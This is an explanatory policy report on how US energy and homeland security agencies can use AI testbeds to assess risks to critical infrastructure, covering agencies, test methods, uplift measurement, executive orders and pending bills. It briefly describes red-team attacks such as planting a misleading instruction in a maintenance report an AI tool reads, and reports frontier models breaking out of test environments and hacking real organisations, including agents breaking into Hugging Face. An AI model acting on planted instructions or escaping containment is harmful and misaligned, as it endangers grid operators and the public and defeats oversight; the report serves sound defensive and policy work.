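# AI evaluation testbeds for critical infrastructure: how energy and homeland security agencies can assess AI-related risk

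## What AI testbeds for infrastructure are, and which agencies have them

An AI evaluation testbed is a controlled facility, simulated or physical, where engineers and scientists test AI systems under conditions that resemble real use or misuse. A testbed for an electricity grid might connect a computer model of the network to a few real protective devices. A testbed for biological risk might be a laboratory where volunteers attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous procedures, some with an AI model's help and some without. The aim is to measure risks before they cause harm outside the testbed. In the United States, this work falls mainly to the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and a testing centre in the Department of Commerce.

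A 2001 statute defines "critical infrastructure" as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Presidential directives divide this infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, chemicals, dams and communications. Private companies own much of it, and federal programmes rely mostly on their voluntary cooperation. An agency that wants to know how an AI tool behaves in a control room therefore usually has to ask a company for the data, and companies have reason to be wary of sharing details of their weak points. From 2006, a legal framework let agencies and companies talk in confidence. DHS ended it in March 2025 and proposed a replacement in July 2026, as Geller reported in *DHS proposes new critical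 infrastructure security framework* (2026).

Much of the risk lies in operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as generators, breakers and pumps. A company loses data or working time when an office computer fails, but an OT failure can open a breaker, stop a pump or ruin a transformer, which can take many months to replace. These physical effects are the main reason for trying an AI system on a copy of the grid first.

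Each critical infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, called its sector risk management agency. The Department of Energy describes these agencies as the everyday link between a sector and the federal government, with their own programmes for managing the sector's risks. The department fills this role for energy through its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). Within DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates all 16 sectors. CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* lists DHS as the lead for chemicals, dams, communications and several other sectors. An AI tool that runs a hydroelectric dam's turbines concerns both departments, because DHS leads the dams sector and the Department of Energy leads the energy sector, which the dam supplies with power.

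### One AI tool, four kinds of test

Suppose a utility buys an AI tool that recommends which power line to switch off. Switching off a line can help a grid because electricity divides itself among all the paths open to it, so a weak line can limit how much a strong one carries. For example, take a power station that sends 180 megawatts to a city. The direct line can carry 200. A detour through a second town has twice the electrical impedance, so it takes a third of the flow, 60 megawatts, but its wires are built for only 50. If the operator switches off the detour, all 180 megawatts move to the direct line, which is within its limit. But the city then depends on one line to that power station, and a storm could bring it down.

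A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, would present the tool with perhaps a thousand stored grid situations and count how often it picks the line that experienced engineers would pick. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, and a buyer could use it to compare five products in an afternoon. But it doesn't simulate what happens after the tool answers, such as a storm an hour later.

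Red-teaming means that people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A red team might feed the tool a false reading, or plant a misleading instruction in a maintenance report the tool reads, to get it to recommend opening the one line the city needs. A successful attack shows the utility a real weakness, but the tool may still have weaknesses even if this team finds none in the time it has.

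A cyber range is an isolated copy of a computer network where attackers and defenders practise against each other. Here the range would reproduce the utility's office and control-room networks. The exercise would test whether an intruder can get from an employee's email to the tool's data feed, and measure how soon the defenders notice. The range may leave out the grid or model it only crudely.

A testbed simulates the effects of acting on the tool's advice. The tool recommends a switch, and an operator accepts or refuses it. If the operator accepts, the simulated line opens, the power redistributes itself, and engineers watch the following hours, including the storm. They may also connect real devices to the simulation, which is known as hardware-in-the-loop testing. This can show, for example, that a protective relay trips sooner than it does in the computer model. The categories overlap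 in practice, since a testbed can replay a benchmark, host a red team, and use a cyber range as its network. A testbed's results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated grid resembles the real one.

The Energy Department also uses "AI testbed" to mean a next-generation computing system. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes such systems at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to machines with hundreds of nodes. Researchers use them largely to test how well new chips from companies such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova run AI and scientific software, rather than whether an AI system is safe to connect to a substation. Laboratory teams also red-team AI models on these machines, some of which can hold classified data. Still, a budget line for "AI testbeds" may fund processors but no simulated grid.

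### AI inside infrastructure, and AI in an attacker's hands

A testbed for infrastructure may test whether AI that a utility uses in its infrastructure fails or can be compromised by an attack. It may instead test whether AI helps someone attack infrastructure or build a weapon.

The experiments have little in common. To study AI inside infrastructure, engineers test a particular product in a particular setting, ideally comparing the results with how operators manage without it. To study misuse, they usually test a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The setting matters less here, because a model that anyone can reach over the internet can help an attacker anywhere. Different people can also fix the problems found. A utility can limit or disconnect a faulty tool, but only the AI company can retrain a frontier model or restrict access to it,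 and the company cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them for download.

CESER's research programme on the subject, AI-FORTS, covers both. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme into three pillars. "Secure From AI" deals with attackers who use AI, and includes methods for evaluation and stress-testing. "Secure AI" hardens AI that operates, controls or defends energy systems. "Secure With AI" develops defensive tools, such as intruder detection, each of which adds new AI to the infrastructure. Sage Briscoe, who heads AI-FORTS, has warned that organisations must check whether new software gives attackers another way in, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. The site dates the programme's launch to 2024.

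CESER has funded four AI-FORTS projects at Sandia National Laboratories, according to Sandia's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. Three develop defences. CALYPSO is to detect threats and explain their causes to human defenders, GANDALF is to find anomalies in grid data with large language models, and CyPhyAI is to select responses to an attack and, in some cases, carry them out on its own. Only the fourth, STAISYS, is a testbed in the sense used here. Its team will place AI in emulated energy systems, simulate attacks on them, and statistically estimate the damage from each kind of attack, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced another testbed, Mjölnir, in April 2026.

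An older Sandia project, C2E2, shows why defensive tools need testing as well. According to Energy Department figures reported by ExecutiveGov, it detects and locates cyber threats on the grid with 95 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is less useful when attacks are rare. Suppose that one stretch of data in a thousand contains an attack, and that the tool errs 5 per cent of the time in both directions. It would raise about 51 alarms per thousand stretches, and only about one would be real. The published figure is not enough to tell whether C2E2 would perform this way in a control room. Researchers could find out by running it in a testbed for weeks on mostly uneventful data.

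### Uplift and elicitation

Testers who study misuse often measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other resources already available to them. Suppose 10 of 100 people with an internet connection succeed at a task, while 16 succeed in a similar group of 100 who also have an AI model. The uplift is six percentage points. This result depends on the comparison group. If the first group had worked without the internet, the model might have looked far more dangerous, because the measured uplift would have included help that a search engine also provides. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is nearly five points, so chance could easily explain the whole gap.

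Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A model that solves a task once in twenty tries will probably look harmless to a tester who tries once. But an attacker who can try twenty times and tell which attempt worked has about a 64 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the attempts are independent. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is, so the first thing to ask about a reassuring result is how hard the testers tried. For AI used inside infrastructure, testers instead mainly need to know how the tool behaves as the utility will configure it.

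### Who does what

Responsibility is spread over three departments and the Pentagon, and several of the bodies have changed their name or disappeared since 2024. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Body | Parent | Part in AI testing | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESER | Energy | Leads for the energy sector; funds AI-FORTS | Both |
| National laboratories | Energy | Build testbeds and run experiments | Both |
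| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Energy | Holds classified knowledge of nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| CAISSI | Commerce | Leads unclassified tests of AI models | Misuse |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Pentagon | Supplies cyber expertise; oversees security of sensitive government systems | Both |
| CISA | DHS | Coordinates the 16 sectors; issues guidance | Both |
| Science and Technology Directorate | DHS | Funds research and laboratories | Both |
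| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | DHS | None: closed in 2026 | – |

The Energy Department has most of the equipment. When the Commerce centre set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security in November 2024, ten of the department's laboratories joined, alongside the Pentagon, DHS and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Three of the ten, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are NNSA laboratories, though the announcement did not list NNSA separately. Their involvement matters because a tester cannot judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct without knowing classified facts.

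The Commerce centre has had three names in three years. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI created it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI companies, leads unclassified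 evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models. Its leadership is less settled. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report in The Information. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had yet commented on that report.

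According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, the NSA has formal authority over national security systems, the government's own most sensitive networks, and a presidential memorandum made its director the "national manager" for them. That authority does not extend to a utility's control room, but the NSA also gives advice beyond those systems. In October 2026 the NSA, CISA and CAISSI jointly published voluntary guidance for AI companies on containing AI agents during tests. AI agents are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The guidance followed a summer in which models from several companies had broken out of test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

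DHS has changed the most. CISA's October 2026 strategy commits it to lead the assessment of AI that could improve infrastructure operations and to help operators find the operational technology on their own networks, according to ExecutiveGov. It may have to do this with far fewer people, since the Congressional Research Service cites press reports from spring 2025 that departures could affect up to a third of the workforce. CISA's power to regulate security at chemical plants lapsed in July 2023, so it can offer those plants a test but cannot use that power to require one. The Science and Technology Directorate survives. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* includes about $427 million for the directorate's research and development in fiscal 2026, but that money also has to pay for work on subjects other than AI, such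 as opioid detection.

In the fiscal 2026 spending law, Congress approved the administration's request to dismantle the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, once an obvious place in DHS for work on chemical and biological misuse (Painter, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, 2026). The office's training staff went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and its radiation detectors to Customs and Border Protection (Coyle, *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, 2026). A civil-service coordinator now oversees the work an assistant secretary used to run, and Coyle expects the subject to lose influence in the department as a result. Any older plan that assigns AI tests to that office will need to assign them elsewhere.

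## Deciding whether government should run the tests, and which agency

An agency that wants to know whether an AI system endangers infrastructure can run the tests itself, pay someone else to run them, or leave them to vendors and utilities. The best-known precedent for a government test is a 2007 experiment that did not involve AI.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an Energy Department site with its own power lines and substations, used computer commands to wreck a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. DHS paid for the experiment, now known as the Aurora test. The engineers connected the generator to the laboratory's grid through a digital relay, a device that normally protects such machines. They sent commands that repeatedly disconnected the generator and reconnected it out of step with the grid. Each reconnection wrenched the shaft, because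 the much larger grid forced the generator back into step almost at once. The machine shook, threw off parts and poured out smoke. It was beyond repair after about three minutes, including pauses to inspect the damage.

The test showed that digital commands alone could destroy heavy equipment, but not how easily an outsider could reach such a relay, or how many generators on the real grid lacked the extra protection that would have prevented the damage. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, warned utilities about the problem that year and was still issuing recommendations on it in 2010.

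### The case for government testing, and the objections

A utility that ran the Aurora test alone would have gained little, because it would have lost a generator while other utilities learned from the result for free. Testing an AI tool that many utilities might buy presents the same problem. Suppose a thorough test costs $5 million and saves each of 1,000 utilities $20,000 in avoided damage. The total saving is four times the cost, but no single utility would spend $5 million to save $20,000. Utilities can pool their money, and already do through the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry-funded research body. Pooling works less well when the losses fall on other people. A blackout can cost a factory or a hospital far more than the utility loses in unsold power, and the potential victims of a biological attack are too scattered to pay for tests of whether a chatbot helps someone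 make a pathogen.

Testers also need to know what attackers are trying to do, and some of that is secret. An intelligence agency may know which control systems a foreign military has been studying. Without that information, a private tester could spend a year on attacks that nobody is planning. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews of AI models, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the government can grant clearances, and much of the knowledge a grid test requires isn't classified. Relay manufacturers and control-room staff have that knowledge, and most of them are in the private sector.

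A vendor that tests its own product can choose easy conditions and keep quiet about bad results. A government tester doesn't depend on sales, but it may have its own reasons for wanting AI to succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because a 1954 law charged it with both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of playing down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

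The Energy Department descends from the half of the old Atomic Energy Commission that promoted nuclear power, and it now promotes AI too. It runs the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, and it has offered some of its land for AI data centres. The conflict between promoting AI and testing it is milder for now than the commission's was, because the commission could license reactors and the department has no power to license AI. The conflict would become serious if Congress let the department decide which models a company may release. A laboratory can reduce it by having its testers report to an office whose budget doesn't depend on AI being adopted.

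Private evaluators also usually see only what a company lets them see. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review of how fast Anthropic is developing AI, drawing on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but that the company had redacted a lot and that this made the work harder to check. University researchers can often publish more freely, but few have a power grid they can risk damaging in tests.

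Government secrecy also hinders defenders, because a utility engineer without a clearance cannot fix a weakness described only in a classified report. DHS restricted the technical details of the Aurora test for years. In 2014 it released more than 800 pages about the test, apparently by mistake, in reply to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

A government test may also reassure people more than it should. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have some dangerous ability, and that testers find it 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. They would catch 14 and miss six, so six of the 86 models that pass, or about 7 per cent, would be dangerous. The test cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 7, but a utility that takes "tested by the government" to mean "safe" may drop its other precautions and end up worse off.

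Understaffing makes such misses more likely. CISA has lost staff, and Senate appropriators want to rebuild it. MeriTalk reports that their fiscal 2027 proposal includes about $2.68 billion for the agency, $77 million more than the year before, with over $60 million to fill critical posts. It would set aside at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing, but to protect civilian agencies rather than utilities.

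The strength of these objections depends on the test. The case for government testing is strongest when a test requires secret information or a willingness to break equipment. It is weaker for comparisons of ordinary commercial tools. A university could run the previous section's benchmark of line-switching tools, for example, if a utility supplied the data.

### What presidents have ordered

Section 4.1(b) of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Energy Department to build AI testbeds. The Secretary of Energy had 270 days to plan the testbeds and a set of tools for evaluating AI models. The tools had to cover at least nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security threats. The testbeds also had to be able to assess what AI systems might do in the near future.

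Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 divided AI testing among agencies by subject. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, became the main point of contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The NSA was to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy Department, DHS and the institute were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks together.

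President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. This ended the Energy Department's duty under section 4.1(b), but it did not close any laboratory, and CESER still funds testbed work through AI-FORTS. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the Commerce centre in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have the relevant expertise. The plan also recommended that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in AI testbeds, mainly to pilot new AI systems in realistic settings and help them reach the market rather than to find out how they cause harm. The plan only made recommendations and created no legal duty to test anything.

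Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower than Biden's order. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director and several others. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The order rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

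The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear risks, or the Energy Department. The department could take part only as one of the unnamed "other agencies" with which the lead agencies are to coordinate "as appropriate". It does have a role under a separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, issued three days later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs the Secretary of Energy and several defence and intelligence officials to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. That help could include joint testing, but its aim is to protect AI technology from attackers, so testing whether a model helps someone attack a substation would need a different justification.

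The Congressional Research Service also notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. However, the Service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After that, developers may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary review.

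### The secret framework and the White House Accord

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement is some evidence that the scheme operates, but it doesn't show how hard the testers tried or what they found.

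On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control over frontier models that the companies agreed to. A company monitors its models for risks that include cyber, biological and chemical threats, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers. The accord thus covers subjects that the June order omits. But the external auditor's task is to judge whether a company's controls work, which it could do without connecting a model to a simulated grid.

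The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". At a Senate hearing the next day, Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, including contacts with infrastructure providers. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of the four comes from Energy, DHS or Commerce. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed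 Clayton's appointment but said it was unclear whether the new role would include reviewing advanced models.

CISA's absence may matter more than the force's lack of a defined role. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House has left CISA out of its public discussion of the force, and that experts think the force could struggle to deal with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA already knows many of these companies, while a new body would have to build trust before a utility handed over network diagrams for a test.

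### The mandatory alternative

Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley want to make testing compulsory and put the Energy Department in charge of it. In September 2025 they introduced a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). The tests would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as threats to critical infrastructure, an adversary using the system as a weapon, and loss of human control.

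A developer who refused to cooperate could not legally release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, that minimum would be 1 per cent of daily revenue, so the ban on release would probably hurt more. The bill sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could still release its model. Congress would get evidence in the form of a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and yearly updates until the programme expires after seven years.

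Mandatory testing would close the main gap in the June order, since a reckless developer could no longer opt out, but it would also increase the security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems may attract hackers even under the voluntary order, and a collection of model weights from several leading companies would attract them much more. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) notes that the bill provides no new funding. Ninety days is also very little time to hire red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", the standard the bill sets.

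The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Neither chamber has passed the bill. Unless both do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

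### Would the bill cover today's models?

The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from Biden's 2023 executive order, which used it to decide which companies had to report on their models. Lawmakers like such thresholds because a developer can calculate the number before training begins, without running any tests, but the number is useful only if it corresponds to what a model can do.

In December 2026 Anthropic undermined that assumption with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported. S. 2938 would not have covered these models, even though some of them advanced the frontier. The bill might still cover the largest Claude models. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guessed that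 Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. Other leading companies generally keep their training figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of their models the bill would cover.

McCandlish said a rule based on 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that the threshold had kept a July 2026 incident outside the scope of regulation, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently.

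The research group Epoch AI anticipated this problem. According to its *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, when EU legislators drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 per cent of all training computation, and using more computation in that stage reliably produced a more capable model. Models now gain much of their ability in other ways, such as training on the outputs of a stronger model, and rules often don't count the computation those methods use.

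A lower threshold would help only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 5 × 10²² after seven, when the Hawley–Blumenthal programme would expire. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition under the bill, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which could take longer than a generation of models lasts.

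The June order avoids this problem by measuring cyber ability directly. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it qualifies, and a developer can skip that test under a voluntary scheme. A law could combine the two methods by requiring a short screening test for every model above a low computing threshold, and a full evaluation only for models that do well on it.

### Independent assessors and newer bills

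The NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch the agency's mistakes. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that an infrastructure company can tell whether it qualifies for early access.

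The proposal would make assessors independent of the companies but less so of the government, because the Pentagon would appoint organisations that depend on its contracts. It could still produce a useful second opinion without giving up much secrecy. Liu's examples come from outside the Energy Department, but nearly all of the department's national laboratories, including Idaho, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, have the same legal status and could also serve as assessors. They have the grid equipment that a software institute lacks.

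Other lawmakers would license private assessors instead. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security with power to license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill began as the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 and then split into separate bills for the relevant committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

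Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a stricter bill on November 10. Their American AI Security Act would have the NSA review whether models pose serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

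| Measure | Models it covers | Who tests or assesses | Can government stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Those above a classified cyber threshold, if developers volunteer | NSA and other agencies | No | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Those trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Only if the developer fails to cooperate | In committee |
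| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models | Licensed private organisations | Yes, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Those that Commerce rules specify | NSA | Generally, until the developer follows NSA recommendations | In committee |

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which makes mandatory testing more likely, but its form is still undecided. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto any bill that passes.

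### Matching agencies to tests

All four measures concern the most capable general-purpose models, so they would not normally cover a tool that advises a utility on switching lines. Such a tool might take a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations to train and be unable to hack anything. CESER is the natural agency to test these tools because it is the lead agency for energy, and to do so it needs a willing utility or vendor more than a new mandate.

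The NSA has the deciding role on cyber misuse of frontier models, and an Energy Department plan that ignored this would duplicate its work. But testing how well a model breaks into software does not show what would happen to a generator afterwards. Idaho or Sandia could test the effects on equipment and pass the results to the NSA. The June order leaves room for this because it provides for coordination with other agencies. Nuclear questions belong with NNSA, which holds the necessary classified information.

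No agency is as obvious a choice to test for biological and chemical misuse. CAISSI leads the unclassified tests, the June order omits the subject, and the DHS office that specialised in biological and chemical weapons has closed. An official at Energy or DHS who wanted classified tests could start with an agreement between CAISSI and a national laboratory that employs biologists and chemists with security clearances. The laboratory would handle the classified material, and CAISSI would keep its existing contacts with the AI companies.

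## Choosing which threats to test for

Engineers can test a threat scenario, which specifies an actor, a goal, a target and a route to harm. A general worry such as "AI could black out the grid" is too vague to test, because it leaves open who would do it, what equipment they would attack and how large an outage would count. An agency can run only a few thorough tests, so its choice of scenarios largely determines what it will learn.

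### From a worry to a pass or fail condition

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build each scenario from an actor, a target and a route of attack. They then estimate how many such actors there are, how often each one attacks in a year, how often an attack succeeds, and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected damage per year. They calculate this first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers who use it, and the difference is the risk that AI adds.

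For the blackout threat, the actor might be a criminal gang that can break into office networks but has never worked with power equipment. Its goal is to extort money from a utility that serves a mid-sized city, and its target is the utility's control network. The consequence is a twelve-hour outage for 200,000 customers, which causes about $50 million in damage.

The agency then needs to know which step stops the gang today. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, looked for such bottlenecks in detailed records of past cyberattacks. They chose which kinds of attack to study based partly on more than 12,000 real cases in which attackers had tried to use AI. They counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources, according to Murray and colleagues. In the blackout example, the bottleneck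 is knowledge of power systems. The gang sometimes reaches a control network but rarely understands what its commands would do to the breakers and relays, and a frontier model might supply that knowledge.

The risk AI adds depends on whether it helps attackers past the bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose 20 such gangs each attack once every two years, for a total of ten attacks a year. One attack in ten reaches the control network, and one in ten of those causes the outage. That is 0.1 outages a year, which at $50 million each is $5 million of expected annual damage. If AI raises the success rate of the last step from 10 to 30 per cent, the expected damage triples to $15 million. But if the gangs already succeeded at that step nine times in ten, even a perfect AI assistant could raise the expected damage by only about 11 per cent.

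Suppose the agency decides that a tripling would justify action, such as asking the AI company for stronger safeguards. It can then test whether a frontier model raises the share of teams that can cause this outage, once they are inside the control network, by at least 20 percentage points. The agency recruits teams with the gang's skills and puts them inside a copy of the network. All the teams have the internet, and half also have the model. A team succeeds if, within five days, it cuts off 200,000 simulated customers for twelve hours.

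The agency should write down the pass and fail conditions before the first team starts. The model fails if teams using it succeed more often than teams without it by at least 20 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap excludes zero. It passes if the whole interval lies below 20 points. Any other result is inconclusive. With 30 teams in each group, the model would fail if 12 teams succeeded with it and three without it, because the gap is 30 points and the interval runs from about 9 to 51. Six successes against three would be inconclusive, because the interval runs from about −8 to 28. An agency that asked only whether the difference was statistically significant might wrongly clear the model on the second result.

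A pass would apply only to this step. AI might also help the gangs get into the network or draw new gangs into the business, and the agency would have to estimate those effects separately.

How large an outage must be for an attack to count as a success is a policy choice. PCAST, a council that advises the president on science and technology, recommended national performance goals that define "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. If a city's objective were to keep its hospitals and water pumps running, testers could count any attack that cut their power as a success, however few households lost electricity.

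The same method works for accidents. A triggering event, such as a heatwave hotter than any in an AI tool's training data, takes the place of the actor. The step that prevents harm might be an operator noticing that the tool's advice is odd. AI could weaken that step if operators grow used to accepting the advice, so testers would measure how often operators catch a planted error.

### The risk categories of 2024

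Agencies can check a list of scenarios against two sets of risk categories from 2024, both of which came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order. CESER and Lawrence Livermore used four in their assessment of AI in energy infrastructure, as the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) reported. All four could apply to the line-switching tool from the first section:

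| Energy Department category | Example |
|---|---|
| Unintentional failure | The tool gives bad advice in unusual weather |
| Adversarial attack against AI | An intruder feeds the tool false readings |
| Hostile application of AI | A gang uses a frontier model to attack the utility that owns the tool |
| Compromise of the AI software supply chain | Someone tampers with the tool before the utility buys it |

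In its guidelines for infrastructure owners, DHS groups AI risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. The first includes cyberattacks and physical attacks planned with AI's help. There is no separate category for the supply chain, which matters to a testbed because testers who examine only the finished product may miss a flaw that someone planted earlier.

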